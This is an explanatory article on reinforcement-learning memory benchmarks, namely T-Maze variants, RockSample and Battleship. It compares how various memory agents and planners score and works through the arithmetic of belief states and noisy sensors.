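- SHM (Stable Hadamard Memory) stores information in a matrix and learns which entries to strengthen or weaken at each step.
- FFM (Fast and Forgetful Memory) stores traces of the past that decay exponentially.
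- PPO-MLP is a memoryless agent.

The table gives each agent's success rate, averaged over ten runs, next to the rate for guessing.

| Setting | l | n | PPO-LSTM | GTrXL | SHM | FFM | PPO-MLP | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 5 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Fixed | 5 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| Fixed | 5 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
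| Fixed | 5 | 10 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.23 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Fixed | 10 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Fixed | 10 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Fixed | 10 | 5 | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Fixed | 10 | 10 | 0.83 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random | 5 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.92 | 0.26 | 0.50 |
| Random | 5 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.01 | 0.13 |
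| Random | 5 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Random | 5 | 10 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random | 10 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Random | 10 | 3 | 0.98 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| Random | 10 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Random | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The LSTM, which had trouble with long corridors, is the best agent here. It has a perfect score in 13 of the 16 settings, and its low score of 0.69 has a standard error of 0.31, which suggests that a few runs failed completely. FFM is about as good when all corridors have the same length, but it does much worse when several corridors vary in length.

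Some of the low scores have causes other than trouble replacing signs. GTrXL scores close to guessing even with a single corridor, where there is nothing to replace. The paper suggests that GTrXL's training is unstable when rewards are rare. Some of its runs did learn the task, since it scores 0.61 on ten corridors, where guessing almost never succeeds. FFM scores 0.00 on three random corridors of up to 10 steps, well below the 0.13 for guessing, and the memoryless agent also scores below guessing in most random settings. These agents must have failed at something besides memory, perhaps at getting through the corridors.

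The paper also tested agents in mazes that differed from their training mazes. LSTM agents trained on several random corridors handled any number of corridors, and those trained on corridor lengths of up to 5 had partial success at length 10. FFM agents trained on several fixed corridors could handle more or fewer corridors, but only if the corridor length stayed the same.

### Why a forget gate helps

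A modern LSTM updates its memory cell by

cₜ = fₜcₜ₋₁ + iₜgₜ

where gₜ is the new content, the input gate iₜ controls how much of it to add, and the forget gate fₜ controls how much of the old content to keep. Like the GRU's gate, both lie between 0 and 1. In a corridor, the network can set f near 1 and i near 0, which preserves the sign. When a new sign appears, it can do the opposite and replace the old one in a single step.

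Suppose the cell stores left as +1 and right as −1. Without a forget gate, it could only add, so after the signs left, left and right it would contain +1, which still means left. To correct this, the network would have to add a different amount depending on what the cell already contained.

Constant decay is a partial solution. If the cell shrinks by a factor λ at every step, the newest sign outweighs all earlier ones combined as long as λˡ is below 1/2, where l is the corridor length. For corridors of length 10, λ = 0.9 is low enough, and about 35% of the newest sign remains at the junction. With random lengths, several corridors in a row may have only one step, so λ would have to be below 1/2, and less than a thousandth of the sign would remain after 10 steps. A decay rule that suits one corridor length may therefore not suit a mixture, although FFM is more flexible because it has many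 traces with different decay rates.

The paper tested whether gates matter by replacing the LSTM with a simple recurrent network, which has no gates, and with a GRU. The simple network generalized to unfamiliar mazes in only a few cases. The GRU generalized to different numbers of corridors and, to a limited extent, to different lengths, where the LSTM did better. A GRU uses one gate to control both erasing and writing, so it erases exactly as much as it writes, whereas an LSTM can control the two separately.

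*Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* presents learned forgetting as a hypothesis. The comparison with SHM, FFM and GTrXL cannot confirm it because those agents differ from the LSTM in many other ways, including their training software and settings. The LSTM's lead also disappears in Color-Cubes, a second task from the same paper, in which an agent must track colored cubes that jump to new positions. All five agents scored zero on the two levels that require updating. On the easiest level, with a single cube, the LSTM succeeded in 52% of episodes, while GTrXL, SHM and FFM had perfect scores.

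### Runes that change what the sign means

In October, Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues returned to the Endless T-Maze in *ALER* (2026) with a new agent that combines an LSTM with ten memory slots. At each step, the LSTM's state determines which slot to read, how much of the retrieved content to use and where to write. The write weights for the ten slots always add up to 1, so putting nearly all the weight on one slot replaces its contents and hardly affects the others.

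ALER had a perfect score in 15 of the 16 settings and 0.82 in the other. S5, a recurrent network with a linear memory update, did about as well, with 14 perfect scores and two of 0.80. DNC, an older design with a separate memory, solved only the two settings with a single corridor of fixed length. ALER, S5 and DNC trained for six million steps, while the scores for the other agents came from the January paper, which trained them for two million. Shchendrigin and colleagues also picked each new agent's best checkpoint using the same 100 episodes they used to report its score, which makes the scores slightly too high.

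Longer corridors show the difference between ALER and the LSTM more clearly, because the LSTM already had a perfect score in 13 settings. After training on ten corridors of length 10, ALER still had a perfect score at length 30, while the LSTM fell below 50% at length 20 and to zero at length 30.

The same paper introduced the Rune T-Maze, where the agent has to work out a new answer from the sign it remembers. The corridor has ten steps and the sign is visible only at the start. Along the way, the agent crosses runes that affect which turn is correct:

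- Invert reverses the correct turn.
- NoOp does nothing.
- SkipNext cancels the next rune.
- ResetRules makes the original sign valid again and clears any pending skip.
- RepeatPrev repeats the last rune that took effect.

Each rune in a given version of the task appears in 80% of episodes, at a random place. The rewards are the same as in the Endless T-Maze, but the agent does not observe its position in the corridor.

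The order of the runes matters. If the sign points right and the agent crosses Invert, SkipNext and then RepeatPrev, the correct turn is left, because SkipNext cancels the repetition. If it crosses Invert, RepeatPrev and then SkipNext, the correct turn is right, because RepeatPrev inverts the direction a second time. An agent that only adds up its observations, as MATE does, usually could not distinguish the two cases.

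Shchendrigin and colleagues count how many different memory states a perfect agent needs. With Invert alone, it needs two, one for each possible turn. With three Inverts and a ResetRules, it needs four, because it has to keep the original sign as well as the current answer. With RepeatPrev, SkipNext and Invert combined, it needs ten, or about 3.3 bits.

The table below shows the results after six million steps, averaged over five runs. The "sign only" column gives the expected score of an agent that remembers the sign but ignores the runes. This agent either always follows the sign or always turns the other way, whichever is better. With Invert alone, the rune appears in 80% of episodes, so turning the other way succeeds in 80%. With SkipNext added, an inversion takes effect in 48% of episodes, so following the sign succeeds in 52%.

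| Runes | States | Sign only | PPO-MLP | PPO-LSTM | GTrXL | S5 | FFM | SHM | DNC | ALER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invert | 2 | 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| NoOp, Invert | 2 | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| SkipNext, Invert | 4 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Three Inverts, ResetRules | 4 | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.99 |
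| RepeatPrev, SkipNext, Invert | 10 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.99 |

The LSTM's scores on the two easiest versions are close to what an agent could get by ignoring the runes. With NoOp and Invert, its five runs had nearly identical scores of 0.78, as we would expect if they had all learned to turn the opposite way from the sign. Its perfect score on the harder SkipNext version fits this explanation, because the shortcut helps very little there and the agent has more to gain from learning the actual rule.

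The paper points out that FFM and SHM do worse on versions that need four or more states. The need for more states is a reasonable explanation for FFM, because its score drops from 1.00 to 0.65 or less. SHM never scores clearly above the sign-only column, so losing the shortcut could explain its drop equally well.

GTrXL does much better here than on the Endless T-Maze, where it scored 0.43 on a single ten-step corridor. After a new hyperparameter search and three times as much training, it remembers a sign for ten steps and applies the runes to it almost without error. Its earlier score was therefore due more to how it was trained than to what a transformer can remember.

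ALER uses its memory slots. When Shchendrigin and colleagues cut a trained agent off from them, its score fell from 1.00 to 0.83 with Invert alone and to 0.72 on the ten-state version. But S5 has no such slots and matches ALER in every row of the table, so these tasks do not show that an agent needs a separate memory like ALER's.

Another variant, Rune Multi-Corridor, replaces the two turns with 4, 8 or 16 branches. No agent scored above 0.35 with eight or more branches, and many scored exactly zero, even without runes. The rewards may explain this. With eight branches, a random choice has an expected reward of −0.75, while waiting until the episode times out gives −0.20. An agent that has not yet learned to use the sign therefore gets more reward by never choosing a branch, but then it cannot discover what the sign is for.

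## What does RockSample test?

In RockSample, the agent has to spend steps gathering information that may be wrong, whereas the sign in a T-Maze is always correct and takes at most a short detour to read. The agent controls a rover on a grid with several rocks, only some of which are worth sampling. It can check any rock from anywhere with a long-range sensor, but each check takes a step, and the readings become less reliable with distance. The agent has to decide which rocks to check, how often and from where, and keep track of what it has learned about each one.

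### The rules

Smith and Simmons define RockSample[n, k] as an n × n grid with k rocks. The rover knows its own position and every rock's position. It doesn't know which rocks are good, and each starts with a 50% chance of being good. The rover has k + 5 actions: four moves, one action that samples the rock at its current position, and one check for each rock.

Sampling a good rock gives a reward of 10 and turns the rock bad. Sampling a bad rock gives a reward of −10. Driving off the eastern edge gives 10 and ends the episode. All other actions, including checks, give 0. *DESPOT* (2016), a paper on a later planner, points out that moving and sampling produce no observation, so the rover learns about unsampled rocks only by checking them.

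A check still takes a step, and with the discount factor of 0.95 that Smith and Simmons used, each extra step reduces the value of everything the rover has yet to collect by 5%. On a 7 × 7 grid with eight rocks, four rocks are good on average, so a rover that sampled all the good ones and then left would earn an average of 50 before discounting. A rover that starts on the western edge and drives straight out needs neither a sensor nor a memory, and its discounted return is 10 × 0.95⁶ ≈ 7.4.

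### Counting the states

The rover can be in n² positions, and the rocks can be good or bad in 2ᵏ combinations, so the task has n² · 2ᵏ states. This formula gives the counts that Silver and Veness, in *Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs*, list for the three most common sizes:

- RockSample[7, 8] has 49 × 256 = 12,544 states.
- RockSample[11, 11] has 121 × 2,048 = 247,808 states.
- RockSample[15, 15] has 225 × 32,768 = 7,372,800 states.

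Smith and Simmons's own figure of 12,545 for the first size includes one more state, for a rover that has left the map.

Each additional rock doubles the number of states, so researchers can make the task as large as they like. Smith and Simmons needed larger tasks because the largest of the older benchmarks they used had only 870 states. However, an agent has to remember far less than one probability per state. Ross and colleagues note that checking a rock changes only that rock's probability of being good. The belief state therefore consists of the rover's known position and one probability per rock. For RockSample[15, 15], that is 15 probabilities instead of more than seven million.

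### The first results

Smith and Simmons's planner, HSVI (heuristic search value iteration), keeps lower and upper bounds on the best achievable return from each belief. The upper bound starts at the return of a rover that can see which rocks are good. HSVI repeatedly simulates a path from the initial belief. At each step, it takes the action with the highest upper bound and follows the observation that contributes most to the remaining gap between the bounds. It then works back along the path, tightening the bounds at each belief it visited. The planner can stop at any time, and the gap at the initial belief limits how far its policy can fall short of the best one.

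| Task | States, including the final one | Average return | Computing time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| RockSample[4, 4] | 257 | 18.0 | 577 |
| RockSample[5, 5] | 801 | 19.0 | 10,208 |
| RockSample[5, 7] | 3,201 | 23.1 | 10,263 |
| RockSample[7, 8] | 12,545 | 15.1 | 10,266 |

HSVI's return rises with the number of rocks until the largest task, where it drops to 15.1. The drop is due more to the planner than to the task, since Silver and Veness list later planners with returns above 21 on a task of the same size. After almost three hours, HSVI was evidently still far from the best policy.

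In 2005, Smith and Simmons's *Point-Based POMDP Algorithms* presented a new version of HSVI that passed the earlier result on RockSample[7, 8] in about 6 seconds. After they adjusted for using a computer about five times as fast, the new version was still more than 300 times faster. Most of the improvement came from skipping the many zeros in the belief state and approximating the upper bound instead of calculating it exactly. On RockSample[4, 4], the upper and lower bounds met after 13 seconds, proving the policy optimal. The new version could also handle RockSample[10, 10], which has over 100,000 states.

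### How the sensor works

Smith and Simmons describe the sensor in words: its efficiency falls exponentially with distance, from 1, where it is always right, toward 0, where it does no better than a coin toss. Ross and colleagues give the formula. At a straight-line distance d from the rock, a reading is correct with probability

½(1 + 2^(−d/d₀))

The constant d₀ is the half-efficiency distance. When the rover is on the same square as the rock, d is 0 and the reading is always correct. At d = d₀, it is correct 75% of the time.

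The choice of d₀ makes a large difference, and researchers have used several values. The planning library pomdp-py defaults to 20, according to its *problems.rocksample package* documentation. *Agent-State Construction with Auxiliary Inputs* (2022), which tested learning agents on RockSample, used 5 for its main results. The table shows the sensor's accuracy on an 11 × 11 grid for both values and for 14.1, the distance between opposite corners.

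| Distance to the rock | d₀ = 5 | d₀ = 14.1 | d₀ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 93.5% | 97.6% | 98.3% |
| 5 | 75.0% | 89.1% | 92.0% |
| 10 | 62.5% | 80.6% | 85.4% |
| 14.1 | 57.0% | 75.0% | 80.6% |

### Combining noisy readings

Suppose the rover checks a rock from a distance where the sensor is 75% accurate. A "good" reading multiplies the odds that the rock is good by 0.75/0.25 = 3, and a "bad" reading divides them by 3. The odds start at 1 to 1. One "good" reading makes them 3 to 1 and a second makes them 9 to 1, so the rover's belief rises from 50% to 75% and then to 90%.

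If a rock is good with probability p, sampling it has an expected reward of 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10. This is 0 at the start, 5 after one "good" reading and 8 after two.

More readings do not always mean more reward, though. Suppose the rover decides in advance how many times to check, and ignore discounting. With one check, it gets a "good" reading half the time and then samples for an expected reward of 5, so its overall expected reward is 2.5. With two checks, both readings are "good" 31.25% of the time, and sampling is then worth 8, so the overall expected reward is still 2.5. If the readings disagree, the belief returns to 50% and sampling is worth nothing. The second check therefore adds no expected reward, although it saves the rover some wasted trips. With three checks, the rover can follow the majority, which is right 84% of the time, and its expected reward rises to 3.44, compared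 with 5 for perfect information.

The Tiger problem also requires an agent to combine noisy readings, but its readings are all equally accurate, so a running count is enough. In RockSample, a count can mislead. On an 11 × 11 grid with d₀ = 14.1, suppose a rover gets a "bad" reading from the opposite corner and later a "good" one from the square next to the rock. The count is tied, but the first reading divides the odds that the rock is good by 3 and the second multiplies them by about 41, so the rock is 93% likely to be good. An agent therefore has to weight each reading according to how far it was from the rock at the time.

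Counting a rock's "good" and "bad" readings can still help a planner. Silver and Veness gave theirs a rule that favors sampling a rock if it has more "good" readings than "bad" ones, and driving east once every remaining rock has more "bad" ones. The rule only guides the planner's simulations, and the planner still estimates the belief state separately.

### Walk closer, check or move on?

The rover can learn more about a rock by checking it again or by moving closer, and both take time. The best choice depends on how far away the rock is. Suppose that γ = 0.95, d₀ = 8, the rover is four moves from the eastern exit, and the only rock left is due north. The rover can exit from any row, so moving to the rock doesn't take it farther from the exit.

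Here are three possible plans:

- **Leave:** drive straight to the exit.
- **Walk:** go to the rock, check it there, sample it if it is good, and leave.
- **Check first:** check the rock from the starting position. After a "bad" reading, leave. After a "good" one, continue with the second plan.

| Distance to the rock | Leave | Walk | Check first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8.57 | **10.34** | 10.23 |
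| 8 | 8.57 | 8.42 | **8.79** |
| 12 | 8.57 | 6.86 | 7.74 |

At a distance of 4, the rock is close enough that the rover should walk to it without an early check. At a distance of 8, walking to the rock without checking is worse than leaving, but a single check prevents most wasted trips. At a distance of 12, even a good rock is hardly worth the walk, so the rover should leave without checking.

Other variations on the second row do worse. If the rover makes a second check before it sets out and goes only if both readings are "good", its expected return falls from 8.79 to 8.58. If it takes one step toward the rock before its first check, the sensor's accuracy rises from 75% to 77%, but the return falls to 8.65 because the step is wasted whenever the reading is "bad".

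With several rocks, these choices affect one another. A detour to one rock may bring the rover closer to a second, but it delays the reward from a third. The rover also has to remember its readings, because it may check a rock many steps before deciding whether to sample it.

### The version for learning agents

Allen and colleagues and Tao and colleagues keep these rules but remove the model, so the agent must learn from experience how the sensor works and where the rocks are. Both groups use RockSample[11, 11] and RockSample[15, 15].

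The agent's observation has 2n + k bits. The first 2n encode its row and column, and the remaining k hold one reading for each rock. The observation doesn't include the rocks' positions. Allen and colleagues draw these positions at random at the start of each training run, and only the quality of the rocks changes between episodes. Tao and colleagues also draw the positions at the start of each run. The agent can therefore learn the map gradually over millions of steps and store it in its network's weights. It needs its memory only to track which rocks are good and which it has already sampled, since these change between episodes.

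Both groups set d₀ to the largest distance on the grid, so the sensor's accuracy never falls below 75%. From the opposite corner of an 11 × 11 grid, two "good" readings are enough to make the rover 90% sure that a rock is good. With d₀ = 5, "good" readings would have to outnumber "bad" ones by eight to reach the same certainty. On the 11 × 11 grid, the sensor is slightly less accurate than with pomdp-py's default d₀ of 20. On the 15 × 15 grid, where the largest distance is 19.8, it is almost identical.

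Allen and colleagues describe two further changes, which have opposite effects on how much the agent must remember. First, after a "good" reading, the rock's bit stays at 1 until the agent samples the rock. This makes the task easier because the observation records the reading. Second, after a "bad" reading, the bit stays at 0, as it does for a rock that the agent has never checked, so the agent has to remember the check to tell the two apart. If the bit stays at 1 whatever later checks find, the agent also cannot correct a false "good" reading from a distance by checking again.

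A memoryless agent still has a workable strategy under these rules. It can follow a fixed route past the rocks, check each one from the rock's own square, where the sensor is always right, and sample it if the bit turns to 1. When the bit is 0, however, the agent can't tell whether it has already checked the rock. It would get stuck at the first bad rock if it always checked on a 0 and find nothing if it never did, so the best it can do is choose at random. If it checked with a probability of 0.8 and otherwise moved on, it would find 80% of the good rocks on its route and make four checks on average at each bad one. An agent that remembers its last action needs only one check per bad rock.

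Those wasted checks matter less when the discount factor is higher. Allen and colleagues use 0.99, so four extra steps reduce later rewards by only about 4%, compared with almost 19% at 0.95. At 0.99, walking to the rock and checking it there also becomes the best of the three plans in the single-rock example, with expected returns of 13.9, 13.4 and 12.9 at the three distances. An agent that follows this plan never needs to combine noisy readings, which is supposed to be one of the main difficulties of RockSample. Combining readings may still improve the return when there are 11 or 15 rocks and a long route to plan, but a good score does not prove that the agent has learned to do it.

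### Is the perfect-memory agent's memory perfect?

To measure how much memory could help, Tao and colleagues also trained an agent with a "perfect-memory" input. This input has the same 2n + k bits, but the last k always hold the most recent reading of each rock, from either checking or sampling it.

This input is not a sufficient statistic, because it discards all earlier readings. For example, two rovers might each check a rock from a distance where the sensor is 75% accurate. The first gets three "good" readings and then a "bad" one, while the second gets a single "bad" reading. Both then see a 0 for the rock, but the first should be 90% sure that the rock is good, and the second only 25% sure. Sampling the rock has an expected reward of 8 for the first rover and −5 for the second.

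The input also leaves out how far the rover was from the rock when it took the reading. Sampling after a "good" reading is worth 10 if the rover took the reading on the rock's square, but only 5 if it took it from the opposite corner. One bit also has only two values, so it cannot represent all three of "good", "bad" and "not yet checked".

An agent that relied on this input alone would gain nothing from repeated checks at the same distance, because it would always act on the last reading. At 75% accuracy, its expected reward from a rock would stay at 2.5, while an agent that combined its readings would get 3.44 from three checks and more from five. A better input would give the current probability that each of the k rocks is good. Together with the rover's position, these probabilities would be a sufficient statistic.

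Most of the agents that Tao and colleagues trained with extra state information had no memory, but the perfect-memory agent in RockSample had a recurrent network. They explain that the recurrent network was better at function approximation (learning which actions are best for a given input), even with what they call a fully observable state. But the input is missing earlier readings, so another possible explanation is that the recurrent network did better because it could remember them.

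POBAX compares a memoryless agent, which has neither the stored readings nor a recurrent network, with a perfect-memory agent, which has both. The gap between their scores shows that the stored readings and the recurrent network help in combination, but not how much of the improvement comes from the readings. Comparing the perfect-memory agent with the ordinary recurrent agent is more informative because both have recurrent networks. If the perfect-memory agent scores higher, the ordinary agent is probably having trouble storing or using even its latest readings.

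A recurrent agent that combined all its readings correctly could in principle match or beat the perfect-memory agent, so the perfect-memory agent's score is not an upper bound. A full-state agent, which can see which rocks are good, would provide a true upper bound if it played optimally. Agents without that information could not be expected to reach it, because the full-state agent never has to spend a step checking rocks.

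### RockSample for planetary rovers

RockSample began as a simplified model of a rover's work. In August 2026, *POMDPs for Autonomous Science Exploration* (Guirguis, Wallace and colleagues) introduced a more realistic, extended version. In this version, checking a rock returns between 5 and 50 continuous measurements from five types of sensor, rather than just "good" or "bad", and the sensors' noise grows with distance. Each move also carries a direct penalty, so detours lower the rover's total reward even without discounting.

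The richer readings make planning harder because a planner has to account for every possible observation. In the original task, a check has only two possible results. With 50 continuous measurements, almost every simulated reading is different, so the planner spends its time on a huge number of nearly identical cases and cannot plan many steps ahead. SHM-POMDP, the planner from Guirguis and colleagues, sorts the simulated readings into "good", "bad" and "uncertain" while it searches, but uses all the measurements to update its belief when the rover takes an actual reading.

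Guirguis and colleagues compared SHM-POMDP with a version of the same search that treats every reading as different. On a 15 × 15 grid with 15 rocks and 50 measurements per reading, SHM-POMDP took 4.57 seconds per step, 32.9% less than the other version's 6.81. Its average reward was 18.6% higher (3.31 compared with 2.79), but the 95% confidence intervals were about ±1.6 for both and overlapped widely. SHM-POMDP's higher average reward in 11 of the 12 combinations of grid size and number of measurements is stronger evidence. Its speed advantage is clearer on large tasks with many measurements, and it was slightly slower on the smallest task.

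A second experiment replaced the artificial rocks with mineral data from Cuprite Hills in Nevada. The rover crossed a square kilometer, divided into a 10 × 10 grid with ten rocks, and tried to identify which rocks contained chlorite. Its sensor readings came from a model fitted to airborne measurements of reflected light, in which some minerals look similar. SHM-POMDP gained an average of 0.76 nats (about 1.1 bits) of information, 2.5 times as much as the best competing planner that started with the same knowledge. It reached 80% of the score of a planner that had the true mineral map when it chose its route.

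The competing planners followed routes computed in advance and reduced each reading to the most likely mineral. SHM-POMDP kept the probabilities of each mineral and adjusted its route as the probabilities changed, for example by returning to a rock after an ambiguous reading. The experiment does not show how much each difference contributed. It also tested planning rather than learned memory, since SHM-POMDP had a model of the sensor and updated its belief with Bayes' rule.

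## What does Battleship test?

Battleship tests whether an agent can keep a growing record of its own shots and use it to work out where the remaining ships can be. The agent fires at a grid with a hidden fleet and learns after each shot only whether it hit. Unlike the sensor readings in RockSample, these results are always correct, but each covers a single cell, so the agent has to combine dozens of them to find the whole fleet.

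### The rules

In 2010, Silver and Veness introduced a single-player version of Battleship, a board game in which two players take turns firing at each other's fleets. At the start of each episode, the program places ships at random on a 10 × 10 grid, either horizontally or vertically, with no two touching, even diagonally. At each step, the agent fires at a cell it hasn't fired at before and observes a 1 for a hit or a 0 for a miss. Unlike a player under the usual rules, the agent isn't told when it has sunk a ship.

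Each shot gives a reward of −1, and hitting the last ship cell adds 100 and ends the episode. There is no discounting, so the return is 100 minus the number of shots. An agent that has to fire at every cell gets a return of 0.

Silver and Veness write that there are five ships, each of a different size, but list only four sizes (5, 4, 3 and 2), so the size of the fleet is unclear. Allen et al. and Tao et al. use four ships with these lengths, which cover 14 cells. Neither group mentions the rule that ships can't touch, which lets an agent rule out the cells around a ship.

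The number of states is also uncertain. A ship of length L has 2 · 10 · (11 − L) possible placements, so the four ships have at most 120 · 140 · 160 · 180 ≈ 484 million layouts, many of which are illegal because ships overlap or touch. The state must also record where the agent has fired, and Allen and colleagues put the number of possible firing records alone at about 2¹⁰⁰, or 10³⁰. Silver and Veness give a total of about 10¹⁸ states, which matches neither count, and do not explain how they arrived at it. By any of these counts, Battleship is far larger than RockSample[15, 15], which has seven million states.

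### What random play scores

An agent that fires at untried cells in random order needs about 94.3 shots on average to hit all 14 ship cells and end the episode, and its expected return is about 5.7. In a random ordering of all 100 cells, the ship cells divide the other 86 into 15 groups: those before the first ship cell, those between consecutive ship cells, and those after the last. The groups are equally large on average, so 86/15 ≈ 5.7 cells are still untried when the episode ends, which leaves 100 − 5.7 = 94.3 shots. This holds for any layout of the ships because the order of the shots is random.

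A fifth ship of two to five cells would hardly change this baseline, since random play would take between 95.1 and 96.0 shots. It would matter more to a very good player, because the best possible return falls from 86 with 14 ship cells to 81 with 19.

Silver and Veness report that their planner, POMCP, which evaluates shots by simulating many possible games, needed on average more than 50 fewer shots than random play. With four ships, that means fewer than about 44 shots and a return above 56. It also finished more than 25 shots sooner than a player who fires at random but avoids cells diagonal to a hit. These cells are always empty because ships are straight and may not touch. A ship of length L that is away from the edge rules out 2(L + 2) such cells, or 14 for the longest ship. A good part of POMCP's lead over random play therefore comes from avoiding these cells. POMCP could also learn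 this rule from its simulations, and when it wasn't given the rule, it did almost as well by running more simulations per shot.

In 2011, Nick Berry compared several strategies on the website DataGenetics, each in 100 million simulated games. Berry's fleet had ships of lengths 5, 4, 3, 3 and 2, for a total of 17 cells, and the ships could touch. Random play took a median of 97 shots. A second strategy searched the cells around each hit and otherwise fired at random on one color of an imaginary checkerboard, which is enough to find every ship because even the shortest covers one cell of each color. It took a median of 64 shots. A third strategy estimated where the remaining ships were most likely to be and took a median of 42. It also used information about when a ship had been sunk, so its result is not directly comparable with POMCP's.

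### How a hit and a miss change the probabilities

Allen and colleagues say that Battleship requires an agent to remember its previous shots and to reason about the unknown positions of the ships. The second requirement makes the game more than a simple test of recall, because an agent could know exactly where it had fired and still choose its next shot badly.

Because the answers are never wrong, updating a belief state is simple in principle. The agent starts with all legal layouts and, after each shot, rules out those that contradict the answer. If all layouts were equally likely at first, the remaining ones still are, so the probability that a cell contains a ship is the share of remaining layouts in which a ship covers it.

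A 5 × 5 board with a single ship of length 3 is small enough to calculate hit probabilities by hand. The ship has 30 possible placements, 15 horizontal and 15 vertical. Six of them cover the center cell, so a shot there has a 20% chance of hitting. Only two cover any given corner cell, so the chance there is 6.7%.

Suppose the agent fires at the center and hits, then fires at the cell to the left and misses. The hit leaves six possible positions for the ship, and the miss reduces them to four: one extending to the right and three vertical.

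| Cell | Before any shot | After the hit | After the miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center | 20.0% | hit | hit |
| Left of the center | 16.7% | 33.3% | miss |
| Right of the center | 16.7% | 33.3% | 25.0% |
| Directly above or below the center | 16.7% | 33.3% | 50.0% |
| Left end of the middle row | 13.3% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Right end of the middle row | 13.3% | 16.7% | 25.0% |
| Top or bottom of the middle column | 13.3% | 16.7% | 25.0% |
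| Diagonal to the center | 13.3% | 0% | 0% |

The miss is evidence that the ship is vertical, so the cell to the right is less likely to contain part of the ship and the cells above and below are more likely to. The miss also rules out the left end of the row, where the agent has never fired. A list of past shots would show that cell only as untried, so the agent has to infer that it is empty.

If the first shot had missed, 24 possible positions for the ship would have remained. Each cell next to the center would have had a 12.5% chance of containing part of the ship, compared with 16.7% for each cell diagonal to it. So the result of a single shot decides whether the agent should next fire beside the center or diagonally from it.

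The agent can't treat each ship separately, because ships can't overlap or, under the original rules, lie next to each other. Silver and Veness chose Battleship partly because its belief state, unlike RockSample's, is hard to break into separate parts. POMCP therefore keeps a sample of possible layouts instead of going through all of them.

Looking ahead matters less in Battleship than one might expect from the game's size. Silver and Veness also tested a simpler planner that estimated the value of each shot by playing out random games after it, without building a search tree of later decisions. POMCP, which does build a tree, performed only slightly better. They attribute this to the small differences in value between shots and the large amount of luck in each game.

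### Three ways to show the board

Tao and colleagues use Battleship to illustrate how the same task can reveal more or less to an agent. They describe three kinds of observation:

| Observation | What the agent sees | What it still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Last result only | Whether its last shot hit | Remember its shots and infer where ships can be |
| Perfect memory | A grid with all its hits and misses | Infer where ships can be |
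| Full state | The same grid with the ships revealed | Fire at the ships |

The perfect-memory observation in Battleship is more complete than the one in RockSample, which leaves out earlier readings. In Battleship, the agent fires at each cell at most once and the result is always correct, so the grid holds everything the shots revealed. The order of the shots does not matter, so the grid is a sufficient statistic of the history.

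The full-state agent can finish in 14 shots, all of them hits, for a return of 86. An agent that can't see the ships would need extraordinary luck to do this. DataGenetics calculates that a random player would get 17 hits in a row, a perfect game, about once in 6.65 × 10¹⁸ attempts. The return of 86 is an upper bound, but a poor estimate of what an agent could achieve with better memory.

Learning agents in POBAX receive the result of their last shot as one input. Tao and colleagues add 100 more, one for each cell, to show where that shot landed. PPO's network outputs only a probability for each possible shot, and the program then picks one at random, so without the added inputs a recurrent network would receive the result of its last shot but not the location.

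The extra inputs also help an agent without memory. After a hit, it can fire at a neighboring cell. But if that shot misses, its next observation contains only the position of the miss, with no record of where the hit was or sign that the ship might continue in the other direction. Allen and colleagues gave all their agents the position of the last shot, so their memoryless agent has slightly more information than one that sees only a single bit.

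These three observations could separate the two demands of the task. As in RockSample, a recurrent agent that scored below a perfect-memory agent would probably have trouble with memory. If both scored poorly, the problem would more likely be inference or training. However, the POBAX results include no perfect-memory agent for Battleship. Tao and colleagues instead compare their agents with a fixed strategy, and an agent that falls short of it could be remembering badly, inferring badly or both. *POPGym Arcade* (2025), which shows its tasks as images, provides a fully observable version of each task for this kind of comparison.

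### How the action mask helps

POBAX enforces the rule against repeated shots with an action mask, which sets the probability of choosing a cell to zero once the agent has fired there. The network doesn't have to learn the rule, and training wastes no time on illegal moves. But the mask also records the agent's past shots, so the network has less to remember.

A player that fires at random needs about 325 shots on average to find all 14 ship cells without the mask, and 94 with it. Without the mask, it often fires at the same cell again. When k ship cells are left, each shot hits one of them with probability k/100, so the next new hit takes 100/k shots on average, and the total is 100/14 + 100/13 + … + 100/1 ≈ 325. If repeated shots were legal and lowered the return by 1 like any other shot, the player's average return would be about −225 instead of 5.7.

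With a mask, even an agent that ignores its observations can search the board systematically. Suppose its network always ranks the cells in the same order, for example with one color of the checkerboard before the other. The agent fires at the first cell, the mask removes it, and the second becomes the highest-ranked cell left. The agent works through the whole board this way without keeping track of its progress. Because the mask depends on the whole history, an agent that POBAX classes as memoryless does not choose its action from the current observation alone.

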